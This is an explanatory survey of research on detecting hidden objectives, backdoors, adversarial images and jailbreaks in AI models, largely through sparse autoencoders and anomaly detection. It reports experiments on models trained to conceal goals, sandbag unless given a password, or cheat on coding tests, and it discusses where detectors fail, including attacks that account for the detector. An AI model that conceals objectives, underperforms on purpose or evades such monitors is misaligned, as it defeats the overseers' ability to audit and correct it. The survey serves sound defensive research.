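Later tests of language models often planted a hidden objective or habit instead of a trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that tried to discover the objective succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

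Sparse autoencoders contributed to that success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective partly by inspecting which learned features were active. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had proved a good baseline. He took this as evidence that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. Semantic search could find the objective because the experimenters had planted it through the training data. An attacker who alters a photograph leaves no such evidence in the training data.

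The 2025 game could not measure false alarms because it included no benign models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three. Its red team prepared five models and made the other two do worse on certain tests unless given a password. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

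The investigators' probes for deception gave a correct signal on one guilty model, but they also responded to the distracting habits. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and found active features related to hedging, refusal and programming errors in the guilty models. But the most active feature in the unaltered model during the tests also concerned refusal, so an investigator might have flagged that model too. The researchers could not agree on how much the autoencoders would have helped. They add that a method's success after the answers are known is not strong evidence that it would have worked in the game.

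Models that don't conceal their behavior are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

### Larger tests in 2026

Human teams can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, which investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess to it. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

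With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format, and didn't use the suspect model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For example, on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, although two tools that didn't use the model's internals reached 15.

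A tool can point to the right feature without the agent recognising its importance. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing programs that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A defender reading a list of active features would face the same problem, probably with many more features.

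In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 small models to make decisions from ten listed facts, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of those facts. An agent saw ten decisions from a model and had to predict others. When the model explained its rule honestly, asking the model worked at least as well as using any interpretability tool. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, attribution based on gradients, which measure how the answer responds to small changes in the input, improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

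The researchers' analysis suggests that the gradients tracked which facts caused the decision, while most other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input. Feature-based detectors have the same problem, since an accurate list of what the model represents may not show what made it go wrong. Attribution did well here because the agent already had inputs and the model's answers to them. Attribution would not have found a trigger missing from those inputs.

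### The effect of how a feature was planted

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a behaviour is planted affects how easily tools can find it. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right habit in 41.1% of cases on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers passed the habit on by training a different model on the answers of one that already had it. They found little valid signal from sparse autoencoders.

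Training on a narrow set of unusual texts may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore recommends checking that planting the behaviour changes little else in the model. It notes that several earlier studies, including the 2025 auditing game, did not report whether the activations remained natural.

In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, comparing the altered model with a reference model generally gave the best results. The method in Haselhorst, Flek and Mai's *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also relies on a clean model, but it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. As with the image networks, a clean model helps little if it has the same weakness.

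Another new method works less well on behaviours that were in the model from the start. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of a model to have known habits, then trained a small add-on that makes each version describe its own. On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their own best tool, so the lead may be smaller. On a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, including one the model had not been directly trained to show. It never revealed the objective behind them.

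Shenoy and colleagues then planted two habits before training the add-on, so the habits were already part of the base model. The model described them in 8% and 10% of its answers, up from 0% without the add-on but down from 22% and 26% when the habits were planted afterwards. This drop suggests that tests with freshly planted behaviours overestimate how well such methods would find something a model had learned in its original training.

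## Picking out attack features from a few known attacks

A defender who has some attacked images has an easier task than the investigators in the auditing games, who had to search lists of features without knowing what they were looking for. The defender can compare each feature's activity on attacked and clean images and keep the features that differ most. SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models from May 2026, does this automatically. It is the feature-counting detector from the earlier tests on Qwen2.5-VL. It needs example attacks, but nobody has to name or understand the features it selects.

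### How SAEgis works

The developers of SAEgis train a sparse autoencoder on one layer's activations while the model processes ordinary images. The model represents an image as a series of tokens, and a feature can be active on any number of them. The developers score feature i on image x by its peak (its highest strength on any token) and its extent (how many tokens it is active on):

sᵢ(x) = peakᵢ(x) · log extentᵢ(x)

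Because of the logarithm, a feature that is active on 100 tokens scores only about twice as high as an equally strong feature on 10 tokens. The developers then rank the features by

dᵢ = (average sᵢ on attacked images) − (average sᵢ on clean images)

and keep the top 256. For a new image, the detector counts how many of these 256 features are active on each token and averages the counts:

N(x) = (1/T) Σₜ nₜ(x)

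Here T is the number of tokens and nₜ(x) is the count for token t. SAEgis flags the image if N(x) exceeds a threshold, which the developers set to flag 2% of clean images. SAEgis uses the attacked images only to choose which features to count.

To test whether the dictionary helps, the developers compared SAEgis with the other detector from the earlier tests, which uses the average raw activations of clean and attacked images. That detector resembles the one in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024), which learns one "attacking direction" from a model's activations. SAEgis and the raw-activation detector each have a single-layer version and an ensemble that combines several layers. A third detector, PIP, gives the model an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention pattern.

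### Results in three situations

The developers used three collections of images: NIPS17, from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks; LLaVA, from a project that trains vision-language models; and a medical collection. They altered the images with three attacks, called SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives average F1 scores in percent. The averages for unseen attacks come from the six individual results. For those results, the detectors had examples of only SSA-CWA.

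| Situation | SAEgis, one layer | SAEgis, ensemble | Raw activations, one layer | Raw activations, ensemble | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack, same collection | 93.7 | 97.3 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Known attack, new kind of image | 88.4 | 94.4 | 75.1 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Unseen attack, same collection | 56.0 | 97.2 | 50.8 | 98.0 | 89.3 |

For unseen attacks, the choice of layer matters more than the choice between learned features and raw activations. On NIPS17 images altered by M-Attack, SAEgis had a recall of only 35% when it used a late layer, which passes image information to the language model. Its recall was 91% with the first layer of the vision part and 99% with the ensemble. The raw-activation ensemble reached 100%. Medical images were harder, and the two ensembles caught 90% and 88% of those altered by M-Attack.

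The developers suggest that attacks differ in how they change an image's overall representation but leave similar low-level traces, such as fine textures and edges, which early layers are better able to detect. In the first vision layer, the three attacks activated many of the same features, while in later layers SSA-CWA had less and less in common with the other two, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, SAEgis mostly detects the marks left by the alteration rather than the false content, such as the dog in the panda picture. That would explain why it doesn't need information about which animal the attacker chose.

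### What the autoencoder adds

The dictionary's clearest advantage is on new kinds of image, and it comes entirely from fewer false alarms. The raw-activation ensemble caught more of the attacked images there (99.9%, compared with 96.2% for SAEgis), but its precision was lower (71.4%, compared with 93.1%). In one of the worst cases, the developers set up both ensembles with medical images and tested them on LLaVA images and M-Attack. The raw-activation ensemble flagged about 95 of every 100 clean images, and SAEgis flagged about 10. But with NIPS17 images for the set-up and medical images for the test, the raw-activation ensemble had the slightly higher F1 score on all three attacks.

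A defender may be able to prevent many of these false alarms without a dictionary. The developers examined some of the single-layer detector's failures and found that a new kind of clean image can activate more of the 256 features than the original clean images did, which makes the threshold too low. It can also activate fewer, which makes the threshold too high and lets attacks through. The defender could fix either problem by setting a new threshold on clean images of the new kind, which requires no attack examples. A new threshold might also help the raw-activation detector, since its problem was false alarms rather than missed attacks. The dictionary would then be most useful to a service that receives many kinds of image and cannot set a threshold for each.

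No threshold would have fixed another of the failures, the 35% recall on M-Attack, because the late layer's feature counts for clean and attacked images overlapped too much. The detector was counting the wrong features, or at least reading them in the wrong layer.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and attacked images. The useful information is in which familiar features are active together, and SAEgis needs attacked images to identify which features to count.

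The method needs only a few attacked images. With 10 of them and 800 clean ones, the single-layer version reached an F1 score of about 80% when the developers selected features on medical images and tested them on NIPS17. That is only about 13 points better than flagging every image in a balanced test, which scores 67%. Still, a company that discovers a new attack could build a rough detector after collecting ten examples and improve it as more arrive.

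### How unfamiliar the unseen attacks were

The developers chose the layers partly by using an attack that they later treated as unseen. The 256 features came from SSA-CWA alone, but the ensemble's 99% recall depends partly on knowledge that a defender facing a new attack would lack. A defender who had only SSA-CWA might have used only the late layer, which worked well on that attack, and would then have missed most of the M-Attack images. However, combining early and late layers is a sensible precaution anyway, so a careful defender could have built much the same ensemble.

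The attacks are also related. M-Attack and FOA-Attack activated almost the same features, so they amount to little more than one unseen attack. All three attacks use other models to build the altered image and rely on it also working on the target model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) improves this approach with a successor to M-Attack that succeeds about 60% of the time even on the most resistant commercial models in its tests.

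A more varied test suggests that detectors can transfer between less similar attacks without a dictionary. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) present a detector for CLIP-style models, which measure how well an image matches a text. The detector compares an image with a fixed list of general descriptions and summarises the matches in 43 numbers, including how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. They trained it on images altered by PGD and tested it on four other attacks.

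The detector's AUROC was at least 0.90 on every attack, image collection and model. One attack, Flow, is quite unlike PGD because it bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. On Flow, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with more than 0.99 when the detector had examples of Flow. A drop of that size can mean much lower recall at a low false-positive rate, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report that recall for the unseen attacks.

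None of the attacks on SAEgis was adaptive. The attackers tried to fool the vision-language model but didn't try to keep the 256 features inactive, so the results show only how well SAEgis detects attackers who don't know about it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did test their detector against attacks that take it into account, and its average AUROC was only about 0.8.

### The same approach to jailbreaks

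Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also used known jailbreaks to select features in language models. They wrapped harmful requests in known jailbreak templates and compared the features on the request's own words with and without the template. This avoids selecting features that respond only to the template's wording, because those features are not active on the request's words. The comparison requires the request to appear unchanged inside the jailbreak.

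For each pair of prompts, they calculated the change d in a feature's average strength. They discarded features whose changes were not statistically significant and ranked the rest by

|median of d| / (standard deviation of d)

This ranking favours features that change consistently. SAEgis instead ranks features by the size of the average difference, which a few images with very strong activations could inflate.

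Assogba and colleagues used the selected features to change the model's behaviour rather than to detect attacks. They shifted the features towards their values on the plain request while the model processed a prompt, which made it more likely to refuse. They selected the features with five jailbreaks and tested them on seven others, six of which completely reworded the request. They also tested an automated attack that repeatedly revises its prompt based on the model's answers. On all four models, their method balanced safety and usefulness better than a similar shift of the raw activations, and this also held for the unseen jailbreaks.

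The dictionary helped here by selecting what to change. Once the features and the size of the shift are fixed, the procedure is equivalent to adding one constant vector to the activations, so the model can run without the autoencoder. When the researchers applied the idea to raw activations, comparing only the words of the request did not help. These results make it more plausible that different jailbreaks share features, but they don't show how many honest prompts also activate those features, and a detector's false-positive rate depends on that number.

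When researchers did test detection, the dictionary's learned features did not consistently outperform raw activations. In Fomin's tests on prompts from held-out datasets, a classifier using learned features had an AUROC of 0.838 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.912 for a probe on raw activations. At a fixed threshold, however, the learned features were more accurate on 9 of the 17 held-out datasets. Their largest loss was on a collection of prompt injections, where their accuracy was 26%, compared with 63% for the probe. On Gemma-3-27B, the learned features were more accurate overall, at 76% compared with 68%.

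Fomin also measured how often a classifier's most important features depended on a single dataset. If feature j has weight wⱼ in the full classifier and weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after retraining without dataset i, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A value near 1 means that the feature matters whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means that its importance depends on one dataset, and a negative value means that its weight changes sign. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most important features on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma were shortcuts. Some of these were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a ranking by that difference alone, like the one in SAEgis, would have kept them. A defender with several attacks could use retention to discard such features. But removing Llama's 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated for them.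 The check may therefore be more useful for explaining alarms than for improving them.

What the selected features represent also matters. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a classifier that uses only features related to refusal and could tell disguised harmful requests from plain ones. A probe on raw activations classified both as harmful, which is better for a defender who only wants to block harmful requests. The refusal features are more useful for finding out whether a disguise has worked on the model.

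### When one input in 10,000 is an attack

The tests of SAEgis used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, whereas a real service might receive one attacked image in 10,000. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the service receives a million images, 100 of which are attacks. With a recall of 96%, SAEgis catches 96 of them. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 clean images. Only 96 of the 20,094 flagged images, or about 0.5%, are attacks. Perfect recall would barely change this figure, because clean images far outnumber attacks.

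The 2% false-alarm rate is also probably too low for images of a new kind. In balanced tests on such images, SAEgis averaged 96.2% recall and 93.1% precision, which implies that it flagged about 7% of the clean images. The rate ranged from about 1% to 22% across individual tests. At 7%, the service would have nearly 70,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 730 would be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he expected that the person monitoring the alarms would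 soon ignore them all.

For half of SAEgis's alarms to be real in the example above, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, or 200 times lower than the rate its developers chose. Raising the threshold would lower the rate, but the published results don't show how many attacks SAEgis would then miss. A test with 100 clean images also can't establish such a low rate, because even a detector that flags none of them could have a true false-positive rate as high as 3%.

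Some deployed systems reach much lower rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens for jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and flags 0.05% of production traffic. If SAEgis kept its recall at a false-positive rate that low, about 16% of its alarms in the example would be real attacks.

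Anthropic's system does this with layers like those described earlier. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a check that uses more compute. In an earlier version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic.

SAEgis could serve as a first stage of this kind. A second detector would then have to check only about 20,000 of every million images. If it also had a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors were unrelated to those of SAEgis, it would confirm 92 attacks and wrongly flag about 400 clean images, so nearly a fifth of the final alarms would be real. But the errors of two detectors that read the same model are probably related. An unusual clean image, such as a medical scan sent to a service that mostly receives photographs, could easily set off both.

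## Flagging unusual feature use from clean data alone

SAEgis needs at least a few attacked images to choose the features it counts. A defender who has none can still record how the model processes clean inputs and flag any input that the model processes differently. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. The method avoids Pai and colleagues' objection, but it can also flag harmless inputs that happen to be unusual.

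### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano described the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model has but does not report. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The predicted video normally shows a diamond because the model predicts that the diamond will stay there. The video would look the same if the model predicted that a robber would swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, so the defender has to find out how the model arrived at its prediction.

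More generally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on an input x, such as how confidently it predicts a diamond. Let D be a trusted set, on which the model behaves normally. The value of f varies across D, and certain mechanisms in the model account for this variation. For a new input x*, the defender wants to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f(x)], with the average taken over D,

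comes from those same mechanisms. If most of it comes from somewhere else, x* is an anomaly. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, whereas ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles strangely. A model can handle a bizarre input in the normal way, or an innocuous one abnormally. This makes the idea attractive for adversarial images, because the altered panda looks innocuous to a person.

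ARC expects this to be much easier than finding a planted trigger from the model alone, as investigators had to do in the blind tests. Here the defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to recognise it.

Erik Jenner acknowledges in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. He suggests adversarial examples as a test, but they also show why a definition is hard to find. A reader of his post proposed a string of characters that makes a model answer "170" to every arithmetic question. This seems abnormal because the answer no longer depends on the question. But if the correct answer is 170, it is hard to tell how much the string contributed.

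The panda example has a similar problem. If the model classifies the panda as a dog because of interference, the classification is clearly abnormal. But if the attacker adds a faint texture that really is more common in photographs of dogs, the model makes the same error for one of its normal reasons, and a perfect detector of abnormal reasons might miss the attack.

In practice, experimenters use a simpler method. They score each untrusted input by how far the model's activations or features differ from those on a trusted set. A defender who collects the trusted set from real traffic might include a few attacks by mistake, but this need not ruin the detector. In the backdoor tests in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the attacks.

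### Measuring distance from normal

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations h are from the trusted average μ, taking into account how the activations normally vary:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies on the trusted set and how much the activations vary together. Suppose the "fur" and "grass" activations in the toy network each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so furry images usually show grass too. An image one unit above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. An image one unit above average on fur and one unit below on grass has a distance of about 4.5, because that combination is unusual even though neither activation is unusual on its own.

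This is useful against attacks that combine ordinary features in unusual ways, but the defender has to estimate a large covariance matrix, Σ. For a layer with 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the trusted set contains fewer inputs than there are activations. Detectors avoid these problems by restricting or simplifying the matrix, but may then miss some unusual combinations.

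With a sparse autoencoder, the defender can use a simpler score, the number of features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set. Computing it requires no covariance matrix and produces a list of features to inspect. The score is zero for any attack made up entirely of familiar features, however odd the combination. It also depends heavily on the size of the trusted set. A feature that is active on one clean input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random trusted set of 1,000 inputs, and a large dictionary may contain thousands of such features.

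Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the strengths of all the features instead. Their detector, SAID, first notes which class an image classifier predicts. It then compares the image's feature strengths a with the average strengths m for that class in the training data, using the cosine similarity

s = (a · m) / (‖a‖ ‖m‖),

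and averages the result over several layers. A low value means that the image does not look like a typical member of its predicted class. If the altered panda made a classifier predict "dog", SAID would compare its features with those of an average dog, and any remaining panda features would lower the similarity. In principle, this could detect the conflict between visible and invisible evidence without any examples of attacks.

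The tests of SAID used eight collections of naturally unfamiliar images, including textures, handwritten digits and medical scans, rather than attacks. On a vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, SAID missed 26% of the unfamiliar ones and Mahalanobis distance missed 35%. On the hardest collection, SAID missed 84%. Its advantage over the best alternative nearly disappeared on ResNet-50.

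The best layer depended on the kind of change. Textures and corrupted images, such as blurred ones, stood out most in earlier layers, while some other image collections stood out most in the last layer. Adding earlier layers also helped a detector that compares an image's raw activations with those of its nearest neighbours, so some of SAID's success comes from using several layers rather than from the dictionary. A defender without attacked images cannot test which layers work best, though this was possible for SAEgis.

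### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine two possible signs of an unusual input: the dictionary reconstructs the activations badly, or it needs many features, especially rare ones, to describe them. Their energy score is

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ aᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

As before, ĥ is the reconstruction of the activations and aᵢ is the strength of feature i. The constant s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i was active.

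Suppose an input has the median error and two active features, each with strength 1 and p = 0.1. Its score is 1 + 2 log 9 ≈ 5.4. A second input has twice the error and a third active feature, with strength 1 and p = 0.001. Its score is 2 + 2 log 9 + log 999 ≈ 13.3. The rare feature accounts for 6.9 of the increase and the larger error for 1.

The logarithm measures how much more surprising an input becomes when feature i is active. If features are independent, the probability of a particular set of active features is a product that contains pᵢ for each active feature and 1 − pᵢ for each inactive one. Activating feature i replaces 1 − pᵢ with pᵢ, which raises the negative logarithm of the product by log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ). A feature that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, and a more common one lowers it. The logarithm is infinite for a feature that was never active in training, so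 a working detector needs a minimum value for pᵢ.

Real features are not independent, which limits what the score can detect. Two features with p = 0.1 add the same amount whether they always occur together or never do. The Mahalanobis distance would distinguish these cases. The energy score can still react to an unusual combination if it contains many features or if the dictionary reconstructs it badly.

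Including the reconstruction error in the score can help detect attacks like the one that raised 20 unrelated features by 0.2 each. If p = 0.1 for every feature and the dictionary describes that attack correctly, the 20 features add about 8.8 to the score. But with a strong L1 penalty, the best description was a single "dog" feature at 0.2, which would add only 0.4. The rest of the attack would be in the reconstruction error, so the first term of the formula could still detect it.

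Suresh and colleagues use only autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, because top-k autoencoders fix the number of active features in advance.

### Typos and Shakespeare

It is hard to know what is missing from a large language model's training data, so the researchers first trained their own small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos. The researchers then added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitals. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more distinct features were active in the sixth layer than on the clean text.

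The energy score rose too, from an average of 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words contained typos. These values are much larger than those in the worked example, probably because real activations involve more and stronger features. The researchers also measured how well several scores separated clean text from text with typos:

| Words with a typo | Energy score, AUROC | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | Entropy, AUROC |
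|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.762 | 0.573 |
| 80% | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.784 |

With typos in 80% of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average flagged 99.8% of the altered texts and 2.3% of the clean ones. A threshold of three standard deviations flagged 88.6% and 0.2%. These are good results, but few attackers would put typos in so many words.

The score also seems fairly insensitive to the random seed used in training. Three more autoencoders trained with different seeds gave nearly identical score distributions, as one would expect of a detector that uses many features together.

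Shakespeare's writing scored 600.4 on average, higher than stories with typos in half their words, and a collection of more modern poetry scored 558.0, though neither was an attack. The score measures how unusual a text is for this model, so a threshold low enough to flag the misspelt stories would also flag much of Shakespeare. A service's operators could add such texts to its trusted set, but only the kinds of honest input they anticipate.

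Larger models are trained on more kinds of text, which could reduce these false alarms but also make attacks harder to detect. On Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80% of words raised the average energy from 771.8 to 858.9, and the scores of clean and altered texts overlapped more than they did in the small model. The researchers attribute this to Llama's larger and more diverse training data, which probably included typos.

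An input can also do harm without being very unusual. Random typos in 5% of words reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. An attacker who chose the typos deliberately could presumably do more damage with fewer changes.

### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues used labelled jailbreak attempts to choose the features in their jailbreak experiment, so it does not test detection from clean data. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreak prompts, and another language model judged 4,571 of the attempts successful and 5,367 failed. The researchers then selected the 100 features whose activity on the last token of the prompt correlated most with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones.

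The researchers used the success labels to choose the features, so some difference between successful and failed jailbreaks was inevitable. They also report that successful jailbreaks activated more features overall, which does not depend on how they chose the features. Using only the number of additional active features, a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around a single group, distinguished successes from failures with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for labeling every attempt a failure.

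Both groups contained only attacks, and the researchers say they did not aim to compare harmless prompts with adversarial ones. A defender would also want to flag failed attacks and, most importantly, needs to know how often harmless prompts activate as many features. The experiment therefore gives neither recall nor a false-positive rate for jailbreak detection.

The features seem to be related to what makes a jailbreak work. Small additions to the model, trained to move the features on successful jailbreaks towards their average on failed ones, cut the success rate of new jailbreaks from 46% to 7%. The model's score on MMLU barely changed. This could be a useful defence, but it requires labelled jailbreaks for training.

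### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a more direct test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named one such as Bob. The detector had to identify the prompts on which a model used the rule of thumb. Because this behaviour was trained into the models and is triggered by a name in the prompt, the test is closer to detecting backdoors than to detecting adversarial inputs.

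The trusted set contained only easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. A detector therefore had to ignore harmless changes in difficulty and names while flagging the change in how the model answered.

EleutherAI reported that detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in earlier work that used only the names Alice and Bob. Detection became harder on many tasks when its later study used more names, which suggests that the earlier detectors were partly detecting the name itself.

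Johnston and colleagues compared detectors that use different kinds of information. One detector measured the Mahalanobis distance of the raw activations. Another counted learned features that were never active on the trusted set. Others used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head affected the model's answer, then looked for unusual patterns of effects. The researchers also combined attribution with probes that predict the model's answer from an inner layer, measuring how changes earlier in the model would affect the probe.

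The table gives AUROCs on Llama for some of the tasks it had learned to answer both ways. The attribution column uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set.

| Task | Raw activations | Learned features | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
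| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.912 |
| City populations | 0.491 | 0.481 | 0.479 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.541 | 0.454 | 0.659 |

The detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic but did no better than guessing on city populations. Results also depended on the model. Applying the local outlier factor to raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.581 for city populations on Llama and 0.987 on Mistral. Anomalies on Llama were generally harder to detect when the model had learned only a small difference between the two ways of answering. Sentiment was an exception, because detection was poor even though the model's behaviour differed greatly.

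Harmless changes in the data could also make the detectors less reliable. In one set of science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, and the best detector on Mistral had an AUROC of only 0.642. This pattern in the answers was an accident of the dataset, but a service could have a similar problem when its legitimate traffic changes.

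Using the learned dictionary instead of raw activations made almost no difference to detection. Across tasks and layers, the two detectors' AUROCs correlated at r = 0.99, so they succeeded and failed on the same tasks, though they did not necessarily flag exactly the same prompts. Part of the reason may be that the researchers trained the autoencoders on the original model, before it learned to answer like Bob, so the dictionary may have lacked features specific to this behaviour.

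Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance on individual texts. With typos in 20% of words, the correlation between the two scores was −0.07, although their AUROCs were fairly similar. With typos in 80% of words, the correlation rose to 0.66. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore catch different inputs, and a defender might gain something by combining them when the anomaly is subtle.

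Attribution gave more independent information, since its correlation with raw activations across tasks and layers was only 0.60. Attribution detectors were worse on average, but they sometimes worked moderately well where activation detectors performed near chance, and the reverse was much less common. The clearest case was Mistral judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the same scoring rule, raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.513 and attribution 0.957. The normal and unusual ways of answering apparently produced similar activations but differed in which parts of the model affected the answer. Simply combining the two did not improve the average result.

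Johnston and colleagues also tried an easier setting in which the detector could use all the test prompts, without labels, before scoring them. Their best method here, which finds directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones, reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with about 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors that used only the trusted set. A defender who can wait and review a day's traffic as a whole may do better than one who must judge each input immediately. But many of the test prompts were Bob's, and he always used the same rule of thumb for a given task. An attack that appears once in a million inputs would contribute almost nothing to the overall pattern.

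The researchers conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but need to improve before they are relied on when the stakes are high. They also warn that the methods could do no better than guessing on a new task. A defender without examples of the anomaly would have no easy way to notice this failure.

### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried some of these detectors on adversarial images. This exploratory experiment is the closest test here of whether adversarial inputs can be detected when the attacker's features are unknown. One detector estimated the mean and covariance of an image classifier's activations, then scored each new image by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from that mean. It had an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist attacks.

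A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would miss most attacks at a strict threshold. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about a third of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and about 13% at a 1% rate. Cheng and colleagues' earlier detector, also trained only on clean images, did better, although the datasets and attacks may not be comparable.

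Detection may have failed on the robust classifier because such a classifier ignores many of the faint patterns that fool a standard one. An attack that still works may have to change features the classifier normally relies on, and the classifier's activations would then look much like those for an ordinary image of the wrong class. The robust classifier may also have less superposition, like Gorton and Lewis's robust networks, and therefore less interference to detect. Or many of the altered images may have failed to fool it and therefore caused little unusual processing. EleutherAI does not report how many succeeded.

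Attribution performed slightly better than guessing across most layers of the robust classifier, but its performance varied greatly from layer to layer on the standard classifier. The advantage on the robust classifier fits the results on language models, where attribution sometimes worked when activations did not, but it is too small to be useful by itself. EleutherAI did not test attackers who were trying to evade the detectors.

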